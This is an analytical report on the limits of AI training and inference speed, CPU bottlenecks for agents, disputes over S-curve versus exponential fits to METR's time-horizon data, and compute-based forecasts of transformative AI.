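Training is a sequence of steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples and the chips calculate how to change every parameter to reduce the error. The next step starts from the changed parameters, so steps can't run at the same time. Developers can take fewer steps by using larger batches, because averaging over more examples gives a more accurate direction for each change. Once the direction is accurate enough, though, more examples add little.

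Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, describe this trade-off with two minimums: the least data that can bring a model to a given error, using small batches, and the fewest steps that can do so, using enormous ones. The critical batch size is the first minimum divided by the second. If B is the batch size as a multiple of the critical size, then

data needed = minimum data × (1 + B)

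steps needed = minimum steps × (1 + 1/B)

| Batch size, relative to critical | Data, relative to minimum | Steps, relative to minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.1 |

Increasing the batch size from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size cuts the training steps by 82% and requires 82% more data. Another tenfold increase cuts the remaining steps by only 45% and requires 5.5 times as much data. Training with the largest batch that the hardware allows can therefore be a poor choice, as *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also notes.

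Bergsma and colleagues at the chip maker Cerebras trained hundreds of language models and found that the critical batch size grows with the amount of training data and doesn't depend on model size. Other measurements suggest that this size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of data. Ten times as much data would then allow batches about three times as large, but would require about three times as many steps.

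The critical size also changes during training. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) took saved copies of two OLMo language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, from various points in training and trained each copy further with several batch sizes. The critical size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. It was similar for both models.

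They then trained the smaller model again, doubling the batch size whenever the critical batch size had grown enough. This took 43% fewer steps and gave a slightly better result. Developers can therefore remove some serial steps without faster hardware.

### How large a training run can get

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated when serial steps would limit the size of a training run. For their main estimates, they assumed a three-month run, a model with 100 layers, batches of 4 million tokens and 20 training tokens per parameter. They also assumed that each matrix multiplication would take at least 9 microseconds, including the exchange of results between chips.

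Each step goes forwards and then backwards through the layers, with two multiplications per layer each way. It therefore takes at least

4 × 100 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds

even with unlimited chips. Three months leave time for about 2.2 billion such steps, which could process 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 4.3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so the largest possible run is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

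Efficiency would fall much earlier, because spreading a run over more chips gives each one a smaller piece of every multiplication, so it spends more of its time moving data. In simulations with H100s, utilisation fell below 80% of the level a single chip can sustain when runs reached about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Developers could still do larger runs by adding chips, but each chip would contribute less.

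If the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, they now use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a quarter of the level at which efficiency would start to fall. They would reach that level in late 2027 and the latency limit in early 2032. Developers would probably run out of money before reaching the latency limit, because a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost more than $1 trillion at September 2024 rental prices, and a run at the limit would be 20 times larger.

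These limits are uncertain because they rise with the square of both the batch size and the length of the run. In the simplified formulas, a nine-month run could be nine times as large as a three-month run. With batches of 17 million tokens, the plateau in the OLMo models, the latency limit would be about 18 times as high.

Much depends on how fast batches can grow. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's baseline, the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute. In a more optimistic case, it grows with about the cube root, and efficiency holds up until 3 × 10³³ FLOP. The later finding that it grows with the square root of the data falls between the two. In their model, data grow with the square root of compute, so the critical batch size would grow with about the fourth root of compute. This suggests the baseline is too pessimistic, but the finding comes from small models and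 has to be extrapolated to ones thousands of times larger.

Better hardware could help too, but only if it moves data faster. The H100 reached its efficiency limit at slightly fewer FLOP than the older A100, because its arithmetic had improved more than its network connections. Cutting latency to a tenth and connecting all the chips with fast links raised the limit to 5 × 10³¹ FLOP. A faster thread on an ordinary processor would make almost no difference.

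### Writing one token at a time

A language model usually writes one token at a time, using the text so far to choose the next. It can read a long prompt in parallel, but it can't start on the hundredth token of its answer until it has the ninety-ninth.

Memory speed usually limits how fast one user gets an answer. To produce a token, the chip has to fetch every parameter that the model uses, but for a single user it does only one multiplication with each. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity sits idle. The most tokens per second that one user can get is therefore

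memory speed / size of the parameters used per token

An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second from memory. The table applies the formula to a 30-billion-parameter model and shows how three changes, all common by 2026, raise the limit.

| Model and chip | Data fetched per token | Most tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit parameters, H100 | 60 GB | 56 |
| 4-bit parameters | 15 GB | 220 |
| Only 3 billion parameters used per token | 1.5 GB | 2,200 |
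| Memory of 8 terabytes per second, as on the B200 | 1.5 GB | 5,300 |

Real speeds are lower because the chip must also fetch stored data about the earlier text, and because every layer adds latency. Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks and send each token to a few of them, so they use only some of their parameters for each token.

Developers can also use the idle arithmetic capacity to generate text faster. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which replaces some of the serial work with parallel work. If the small model drafts four tokens and each has an 80% chance of being right, the large model produces 3.4 tokens per pass on average.

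Another option is to split the parameters across several chips, which fetch their shares at the same time but then have to exchange results. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put a typical exchange between eight linked chips at about 10 microseconds. With one exchange in each of 100 layers, a token takes at least a millisecond, which limits the speed to 1,000 tokens per second without speculative decoding.

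Serving several users at once makes better use of the chip but doesn't make any one answer faster. The gains shrink as the chip's memory fills. In *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025) tested a model that solves maths problems with an online calculator. Handling two requests at once instead of one raised throughput 1.9-fold, but handling 128 instead of 64 raised it only 1.4-fold.

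Speed per user matters more now that models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. At 100 tokens per second, a chain of 100,000 tokens takes 17 minutes, even if the data centre has thousands of spare chips.

### Are some problems inherently serial?

Some problems may need many steps done in sequence, whatever the hardware. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that parallel computing alone is not enough for many important problems in machine learning, including reasoning, planning and the simulation of physical systems. The paper uses Sudoku as an example. A solver can fill in many squares of an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard puzzle each square depends on others, so extra solvers help little even if the total work is the same.

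The formal argument comes from complexity theory, which studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size. Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if a circuit with a reasonable number of components can solve it in a number of layers that grows only with a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. A problem is inherently serial if no such circuit exists. Adding 100 numbers looks serial if a program keeps a running total, but adding pairs at the same time takes only seven rounds, and a million numbers take 20.

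One example is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. Eight rules determine each cell's next state from its current state and its two neighbours' states. Other researchers have proved that this system can carry out any computation, so a general shortcut for predicting its distant future would be a shortcut for every step-by-step computation. Colliding billiard balls can also carry out any computation, which is why Liu and colleagues include physical simulation.

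A transformer, the usual design for language models, has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of serial steps before it produces a token. It can do more steps by writing out its reasoning. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens runs its layers 1,000 times, for 100,000 serial steps, and each token can build on the earlier ones. The hypothesis helps explain why models solve harder problems when they reason at length.

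Liu and colleagues also prove a limit for diffusion models, which turn noise into an image or text over many rounds. If the underlying network has a fixed number of layers, adding rounds doesn't let the model solve inherently serial problems. In theory, a network with a fixed number of layers could do the same work as all the rounds together.

The argument assumes that some problems that can be solved reasonably fast step by step can't be solved fast in parallel. Most specialists believe this, but nobody has proved it. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their results concern the hardest cases of a problem. A parallel method may solve most cases that come up in practice, or give a good enough approximation. Weather forecasters, for instance, don't need the exact path of every molecule. For problems that require a search through an exponential number of possibilities, the total amount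 of computation matters more than the order in which it is done.

Even if the hypothesis is correct, it gives little reason to expect the single-thread slowdown to hold back language models. It concerns the number of steps, and each step of a language model is a large parallel multiplication that an AI chip does much faster than an ordinary thread. Liu and colleagues call for faster sequential hardware, but their example is a Cerebras chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, which reduces the time per step by keeping data close to the arithmetic circuits and doesn't need a faster conventional core.

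### Agents that wait for ordinary processors

AI agents depend more directly on ordinary processors. A coding agent writes a command, waits while a processor compiles the program or runs its tests, reads the output and decides what to do next. Much of this software was written for ordinary processors and can't easily be moved to AI chips.

Raj and colleagues, from Georgia Tech and Intel, measured how much time five kinds of agent spent on such work. They used two machines with fast ordinary processors, one of which had a faster graphics processor than the other. The table shows the share of total time that three of the agents spent on it.

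| Agent's work outside the model | Slower graphics processor | Faster graphics processor |
|---|---|---|
| Searching a large document collection | 81–83% | up to 89% |
| Modelling the shapes of large molecules | 85% | 88% |
| Running code for programming tasks | 25–38% | up to 65% |

By Amdahl's law, if an agent spends 65% of its time running code on ordinary processors, an infinitely fast graphics processor would make it only 1.5 times as fast. But the agent may not need faster threads even then. Document search, for example, can use many threads, and in these tests memory and storage limits slowed it down.

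Larger models probably spend a smaller share of their time waiting for tools, because they take longer to generate text. Raj and colleagues used models with at most 32 billion parameters. Intel cites an analysis of 739 conversations with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which work and waiting on ordinary processors took less than 1% of the time for a single request. With 32 requests at once, the share rose to as much as 15%.

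Adiletta, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*, tested whether agents benefit more from faster cores or from more cores. They recorded a language model's responses on 39 coding tasks and replayed them on an Intel desktop processor, so the agent did the same work each time. They then subtracted the time the model would have taken.

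Increasing the number of cores from one to four made the median task only 3% to 5% faster, and going from four to eight added almost nothing. Raising the clock rate from 2.5 to 5.5 GHz made the median task 15% faster. Faster cores therefore helped a single agent more than extra cores did, but 15% is a small gain for a clock 2.2 times as fast. By Amdahl's formula, only about a quarter of the task's time depended on the clock rate. The rest probably includes waiting for storage and the network.

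Clock rate mattered more when the processor was busy. With eight agents on eight cores, the same increase made tasks 34% faster. Long tasks also gained more than short ones. Results may differ for other work, since Adiletta and colleagues cite an earlier test in which going from two cores to eight cut the delay on a question-answering task 13-fold.

Processor makers disagree about what agents need. Nvidia argues that each agent step should run on the fastest possible thread, even when every core is busy. It sells its Vera processor on this basis, as Ferreira (2026) reports in *Nvidia touts Vera CPU's single-threaded performance as its agentic AI advantage*. AMD stresses total throughput instead. AMD reports in *Agentic AI Needs Rack-Scale CPU Performance* that a 100-kilowatt rack of its 256-core processors does 3.3 times as much work as a rack of 88-core Vera processors.

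Both companies chose comparisons that favour their own products. AMD's figure is mainly about how many agents a data centre can support, including the web servers and databases around them, while Nvidia's argument is about how long one agent takes. Vera is also weak evidence that engineers foresaw agents and designed processors for them. Roach (2026), in *Nvidia says it’s ‘absurd’ to assume that company predicted the agentic moment*, reports that Nvidia attributes Vera's design to basic principles and "product intuition".

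Demand for ordinary processors has risen. *Demand for data center CPUs has surged, and AI agents are responsible* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributes the surge to agents. *Server CPUs are AI boom's next scarce commodity* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that by July 2026 suppliers were pushing Chinese cloud companies into long-term purchase commitments. This shows that buyers want more processors, but not that they want faster threads, since a company that runs more agents needs more cores whatever their speed.

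Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, can have the same bottleneck during training. Ordinary processors may have to run and score the attempts before the AI chips can update the model. In an example from Nvidia, one processor finishes 45% of the evaluations in the time available, while one with cores 1.8 times as fast finishes up to 85%. Adding cores would also help if evaluations were waiting for a free core, but it wouldn't speed up an individual long evaluation.

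### What a single-thread plateau would slow down

A plateau in single-thread speed would barely affect the matrix multiplications used to train models and generate text, but it would limit how quickly an agent finishes a task that involves a lot of ordinary software, and how quickly developers can train models on such tasks.

Suppose an agent spends 38% of its time running code, as in one of Raj and colleagues' tests, and the rest waiting for the model. If the model doubles in speed every year and the code runs 14% faster every year, which is Apple's recent pace for single-thread speed, the agent will be 4.6 times as fast after five years. The model will be 32 times as fast, but running code will take up 91% of the agent's time. If single-thread speed stopped growing, the agent would be only 2.5 times as fast.

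Developers could reduce this delay by running independent tests in parallel or rewriting slow tools. They could also run more agents at once, which would complete more tasks per day even if each task took just as long.

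## What do S-curve fits say about AI capabilities?

S-curve fits to AI capabilities have not yet found a plateau. The best-known fit, published in February 2026, put the bend in mid-2025 and implied a ceiling that newer models soon passed. The dispute over this fit concerns AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes with a 50% success rate.

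### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, gives AI models tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. Skilled professionals attempt the same tasks, and METR usually takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts as the length of the task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid human time for 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

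METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

log-odds of success = α − β log₂(task length)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they are zero when the two chances are equal. That happens at a task length of 2^(α/β), which is the model's horizon. If α is 6 and β is 1, with length in minutes, the horizon is 64 minutes. The model then succeeds on 88% of 16-minute tasks and 12% of 256-minute tasks.

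This curve is also an S-curve, but its horizontal axis is task length, not time, so its shape doesn't indicate whether progress will level off over the years. A horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model works on them, and AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task at its horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

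METR fits an exponential trend to the horizons by fitting a straight line to their logarithms against the models' release dates. In January 2026 METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* gives doubling times for both sets.

| Models released | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

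In the top row, both estimates use the old measurements for models from before 2023. Growth was faster in the later periods with either set of tasks. The choice of tasks also matters, since GPT-5's horizon rose 55% with the new set and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell 57%.

METR considered and rejected a logistic curve because it had seen no slowdown and because small changes in early data can move the fitted ceiling enormously.

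### The Wharton sigmoid

Ge, Bastani and Bastani challenged that choice in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026). They fitted a sigmoid, or logistic curve, to the horizons of the 15 models that METR had counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

In the data used for the fit, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and xAI's Grok 4 had 109 minutes in July, so the curve must have passed through roughly 100 minutes at its inflection point in June. The ceiling is twice that level, so it is between three and four hours.

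The data included a period of slower growth that the curve could reflect. The horizon rose 84% in the seven months from o3 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, a doubling time of about eight months. But part of the slowdown came from the tasks used to measure the horizon. Between o3 and GPT-5, it grew 47% on METR's old task set and 77% on the new one.

Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27.4 for the sigmoid and 339.9 for METR's exponential. If the horizons are in minutes, as in METR's data, the typical errors are about 5 and 18 minutes. Ge and colleagues list several reasons not to treat this gap as decisive evidence for the sigmoid. They judged both curves on the same data they had used to fit them. The sigmoid has three adjustable parameters and the exponential has two. The sigmoid was also fitted to minimise squared errors in the horizon itself, the same measure used for the comparison,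 while METR's exponential was fitted to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon.

Squared errors in minutes depend mostly on the latest models. Predicting twice GPT-4's measured horizon of 5.4 minutes would add only 2 to the mean squared error, whereas missing GPT-5.1 Codex Max's 173 minutes by 20% would add 80. A 71-minute miss on one recent model would be enough to produce the exponential's whole error. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which curve better describes six years of progress.

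### Two waves of progress

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, which makes quite different predictions from the simple sigmoid. It treats the horizon as a product of two abilities:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" ability is what a model can do without special training in reasoning, and the reasoning term applies only to models with that training. Each ability follows its own S-curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the weights of the two curves. On this account, base ability levelled off as it became too expensive to keep enlarging models and their data, and reasoning then became the source of growth. The fitted midpoint is 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The second date is, by coincidence, exactly a year after the inflection point of the simple sigmoid.

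A theorem in the paper covers the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints. At first every component grows exponentially, and their growth rates add up. Each component stops contributing soon after its midpoint, so with three components the growth rate falls from three units to two, then one, then zero. After the last midpoint, the product stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling, so it would need another breakthrough to keep growing.

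In the theorem's simplified version, growth can only slow down, but METR's data show growth speeding up after 2023. The fitted model can reproduce this speedup because the "1 +" in its formula lets reasoning contribute almost nothing at first and then add a burst of growth. So the theorem supports the general idea of staggered waves more than it supports this particular fit.

The two-part model has a mean squared error of 203.7, between those of the simple sigmoid and METR's curve. When Ge and colleagues replaced its two S-curves with exponentials, the error rose to 2,874.7, which they take as a sign that S-curves are more plausible within their model. But the exponential version includes a single exponential as a special case (with γ₂ close to zero), so it could have come close to METR's error of 339.9. The eightfold difference must be due mainly to their fitting the model to successes and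 failures on individual tasks instead of to horizons.

The two-part model stays close to METR's trend until about 3 July 2026, then begins to level off, so data from AI models released in the first half of that year could not have distinguished the two.

Ge and colleagues say they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. But in their abstract they make the stronger claim that the data do not support exponential growth even over shorter periods.

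### What later models did

METR published a horizon of 289 minutes (4.8 hours) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the Wharton preprint. This estimate was already above the simple sigmoid's ceiling of three to four hours, but its confidence interval ran from under two hours to 21, so it did not rule out that ceiling on its own. Astral Codex Ten reproduces a graph with the next model far above the Wharton curve and treats the matter as settled, but the graph has no error bars, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

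Claude Opus 4.6 was stronger evidence. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR added it on 20 February 2026, with a horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. These figures come from the larger task set. If that set raised the sigmoid's ceiling by as much as it raised GPT-5's horizon, the ceiling would be a little over five hours, at the bottom of the interval.

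Forecasters who expected exponential growth were surprised too. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours. By early March she thought this was much too conservative.

In November 2026 METR published results on new and harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. The table compares these results with what each curve implied for that month.

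| Basis of the prediction | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Simple sigmoid | 3 to 4 hours |
| Two-part model | roughly 6 to 13 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 196 days | about 10 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 131 days | about 36 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 89 days | about 90 hours |
| METR's measurement, on new tasks | up to 27 hours |

The 196-day prediction starts from GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and the two faster predictions start from Opus 4.5. The two-part model's low figure is the 196-day trend's value in early July. Its high figure is twice that, because an S-curve can at most double after its midpoint and the base component should have had little growth left.

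A gap of about sevenfold or more is strong evidence against the simple sigmoid. The two-part model is harder to judge. Its prediction was too low, but so was that of the 196-day exponential it was meant to replace, and the two predictions differ by less than a factor of two. Both underestimated the pace before July 2026, so the levelling off that the two-part model predicts after that date has hardly been tested. The fastest exponential's prediction was too high by a factor of three, which shows the risk of extending a trend fitted to two years of data.

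All these comparisons are loose because the tasks changed. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months is a better guide to the trend than a comparison of Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February with the 27 hours in November. Those two figures give a doubling time of about eight months, which would suggest that growth had slowed sharply, but the February interval is so wide that they are consistent with anything from a fivefold rise to a fall. Other evidence also points against a slowdown. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a METR estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably in large part because AI was speeding up the research.

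### Why test scores always bend

Most AI benchmarks report the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. Such a score can't pass 100%, so it has to flatten as models improve, even if the ability behind it grows steadily.

If the time horizon doubles every four months indefinitely and a benchmark consists entirely of one-hour tasks, METR's formula with β = 1 gives the following scores over time:

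| Months from midpoint | Time horizon | Score on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| −12 | 7.5 minutes | 5% |
| −8 | 15 minutes | 12% |
| −4 | 30 minutes | 27% |
| 0 | 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 | 2 hours | 73% |
| 8 | 4 hours | 88% |
| 12 | 8 hours | 95% |
| 16 | 16 hours | 98% |

The score follows a logistic curve exactly. Between months 8 and 16, the horizon quadruples but the score gains only ten points. The inflection point is the date at which models reached the difficulty of the tasks in this benchmark, and with eight-hour tasks it would come a year later. A flattening score is therefore not evidence that AI is approaching a limit.

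To study long-run growth, researchers need a scale with no upper limit, such as METR's time horizon. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, can provide another. It estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model together, so results from easy and hard tests can go on a single scale.

### When the hard tasks run out

A horizon has no upper limit in principle, but METR can measure it only with tasks that models sometimes fail. If a model solved every task, the data would put only a lower bound on its horizon.

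The estimate gets worse well before that point. If two models have horizons of 60 and 120 hours, the longest available tasks take 30 hours, and β is 1, the weaker model would succeed on 73% of those tasks and the stronger on 88%. With ten such tasks, the weaker model would complete about seven and the stronger about nine, so luck on two tasks could hide the twofold difference in horizon.

METR's January 2026 set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, and METR had timed people on only five of them. The extra tasks lowered the upper end of the uncertainty interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But when METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

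Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people affect the level of the horizons more than their growth. If every task took people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous LessWrong author, carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the results in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026). The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were more sensitive. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way, and allowing for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The trend could still be distorted if METR gave the longest tasks to its best people, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

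Equal steps in horizon may also not be equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, re-estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks from the results of 26 AI models. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they see no reason to expect longer tasks to follow the same line, and think it will be difficult to extend the tests much beyond 30 hours. If difficulty rises steeply at some point above 30 hours, horizons could appear to level off while models kept improving at the same rate. A region where difficulty is flat would make progress appear to accelerate when it had not.

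### Judging curves by what came next

An out-of-sample test avoids the main weakness of the Wharton comparison, since a curve gets no credit for matching data it has already seen. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, used such tests on four measures of capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
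- an index of mathematics tests
- an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems

For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the early data and compared their predictions with the later results. It repeated this with one more observation each time until it reached the end of the record. For METR's horizons, the first fits used data up to January 2024. Epoch AI had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors in the six months after the data used for each fit.

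Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines predicted them best, one for models with reasoning training and one for models without it. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on any one measure, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain.

A single straight line fit the WeirdML results best. In that test, a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and AI companies have done little training for those conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the pace of progress hard to detect.

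Epoch AI was testing whether progress had sped up, and none of its eight curves could level off, so the study could not have shown that a ceiling was the best explanation. The slowest curve was a straight line, which for METR's horizons means steady exponential growth, and the quadratic curve was allowed to bend only upwards. The results are still relevant to the Wharton claim, because two of the candidates, the paired lines and a line with a possible break, could have turned to a gentler slope if growth had slowed in 2025. On three of the four measures, a steeper slope fit better.

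A separate reanalysis did include a curve with a ceiling. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four shapes to METR's results up to GPT-5.2: steady exponential growth, two curves that can accelerate, and one that saturates. All four fitted about equally well. Their forecasts for when models would reach a horizon of one month had little in common:

| Shape | Average date for a one-month horizon |
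|---|---|
| Quadratic | November 2027 |
| Power law | January 2028 |
| Steady exponential | September 2028 |
| Saturating | almost never |

The scores in this comparison measure how well a curve predicts each result from all the others, including later ones. This test is easier than Epoch AI's, and it measures how well a curve fills gaps more than how well it forecasts. The comparison still supports the Wharton paper's central point, that the record up to early 2026 could not rule out a plateau, but it does not support the June 2025 date.

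So far, METR's November figures fit the faster curves better. If models start from 27 hours and that number doubles every 3.6 months, they would reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, around September 2027.

### Tasks that need judgement

The evidence of rapid growth comes mostly from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Companies can train models on such tasks with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much where success is harder to verify.

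METR's November tests included some tasks of that kind. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. These results show a weakness but give little evidence of its trend. A score of zero is at the flat bottom of the S in the table above, where ability can improve a lot without visibly changing the score, as it can near 100%. Kinniment and colleagues did find that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

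Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. In a January note, METR (2026) put them at 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, a gap of five to seven doublings. If both kinds of task improved at the pace METR measured in November, computer use would be 19 to 24 months behind software, so its shorter horizons would not mean that progress had levelled off. METR has found similar exponential trends in several fields, with very different horizon lengths.

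Slow growth on real work would be better evidence for the S-curve view. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that company data show such slow growth. He compares time horizons at 80% reliability on actual work inside OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's own figure, which must therefore be about 12 minutes.

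Much of that gap probably comes from the extrapolation. METR's best measured horizon in November was about as long, but at 50% reliability. Horizons at 80% are much shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's figures were about an hour at 50% and about 15 minutes at 80%. The same fourfold ratio would reduce 27 hours to about 7, which is still about 34 times OpenAI's figure.

Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated trend. The data cover only four months at one company, and employees may give models harder work as the models improve, which would slow the measured growth. If growth stayed this slow for another year on a fixed set of real tasks, it would be the strongest sign yet that benchmark progress overstates general progress.

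## How should AI forecasts allow for slower growth in compute?

A forecaster who expects compute growth to slow has to estimate when it will slow, by how much, and how much that would slow AI progress. People disagree most about the effect on AI progress, because AI also improves through better algorithms, and finding them may or may not require ever more compute for experiments.

### Cotra's cap on hardware and spending

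Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), roughly AI powerful enough to reshape the world economy. Cotra first guessed how much compute the training would need, using reference points such as the computing power of a human brain. She then forecast hardware prices, the most anyone would spend on a training run, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the compute needed.

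Two of these forecasts included a limit. Throughput per dollar was forecast to double every 2.5 years until it had risen about a million-fold, which would take until the 2070s at full pace. Spending on the largest training run was forecast to start at $1 billion in 2025, double every two years until it reached 1% of US output, and then grow only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year. By these numbers, spending reaches its limit in the early 2040s, and growth in training compute then falls from about 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold a year.

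Cotra's median date was 2050, so the limit on spending affected it much more than the limit on hardware did. She also trusted her hardware forecast only until about 2040. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that released the report, she warned that many inputs were not well established.

Forecasts from a 2022 tournament show how much the dates would change if compute grew more slowly. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the forecasts of "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records) into Cotra's model. The table gives the chance that the necessary compute is affordable by each year.

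| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date for TAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, fastest growth | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, slowest growth | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

Most of the 40-year difference between the medians comes from two growth rates. The superforecasters expected the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years instead of Cotra's 2.5, and spending to double every 8.4 years instead of 2.5. At their rates, training compute takes about 28 years to grow a thousandfold, compared with 12 or 13 at Cotra's. The superforecasters put the chance of TAI by 2070 below 4%, so they did not accept the rest of the model.

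They tried to be cautious about spending and expected the largest training run of 2024 to use $35 million of compute, but Epoch AI's estimates were already higher by 2023.

Cotra's dates now look too late. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that she was close on hardware prices and spending but badly underestimated algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but their efficiency roughly tripled each year. Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. At that rate, a gap that would have taken 30 years to close takes 16. In 2025 John Crox put the corrected numbers into Tom Davidson's later version of the model and got a date of 2030.

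### An S-curve that gives earlier dates

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, fitted S-curves directly to the price-performance of computers to estimate when a project could run a detailed simulation of a scanned human brain. Such a project needs good enough scanning and neuroscience, and enough computing power within a budget of $1 million to $1 billion.

Sandberg ran 100,000 simulations, each with its own S-curve fitted to a random resample of the historical data. He also tried an older data set and an exponential curve.

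| Curve | Runs in which hardware never suffices | Median date among the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| S-curve, data published in 2006 | 20% | 2064 |
| S-curve, data published in 2001 | 51% | 2059 |
| Exponential | none | 2115 |

The exponential gives the latest date because it follows the slow long-run trend, while the S-curves follow the faster growth after 2000. Switching from an exponential to an S-curve can therefore give an earlier forecast if the S-curve is steeper before it levels off.

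The median dates for the S-curves leave out the runs that fail. Including them moves the median for the newer data to between 2064 and 2080. The older data has no median date, because more than half of the runs never succeed. A forecaster who assumes a ceiling should therefore report the chance of never succeeding alongside the date.

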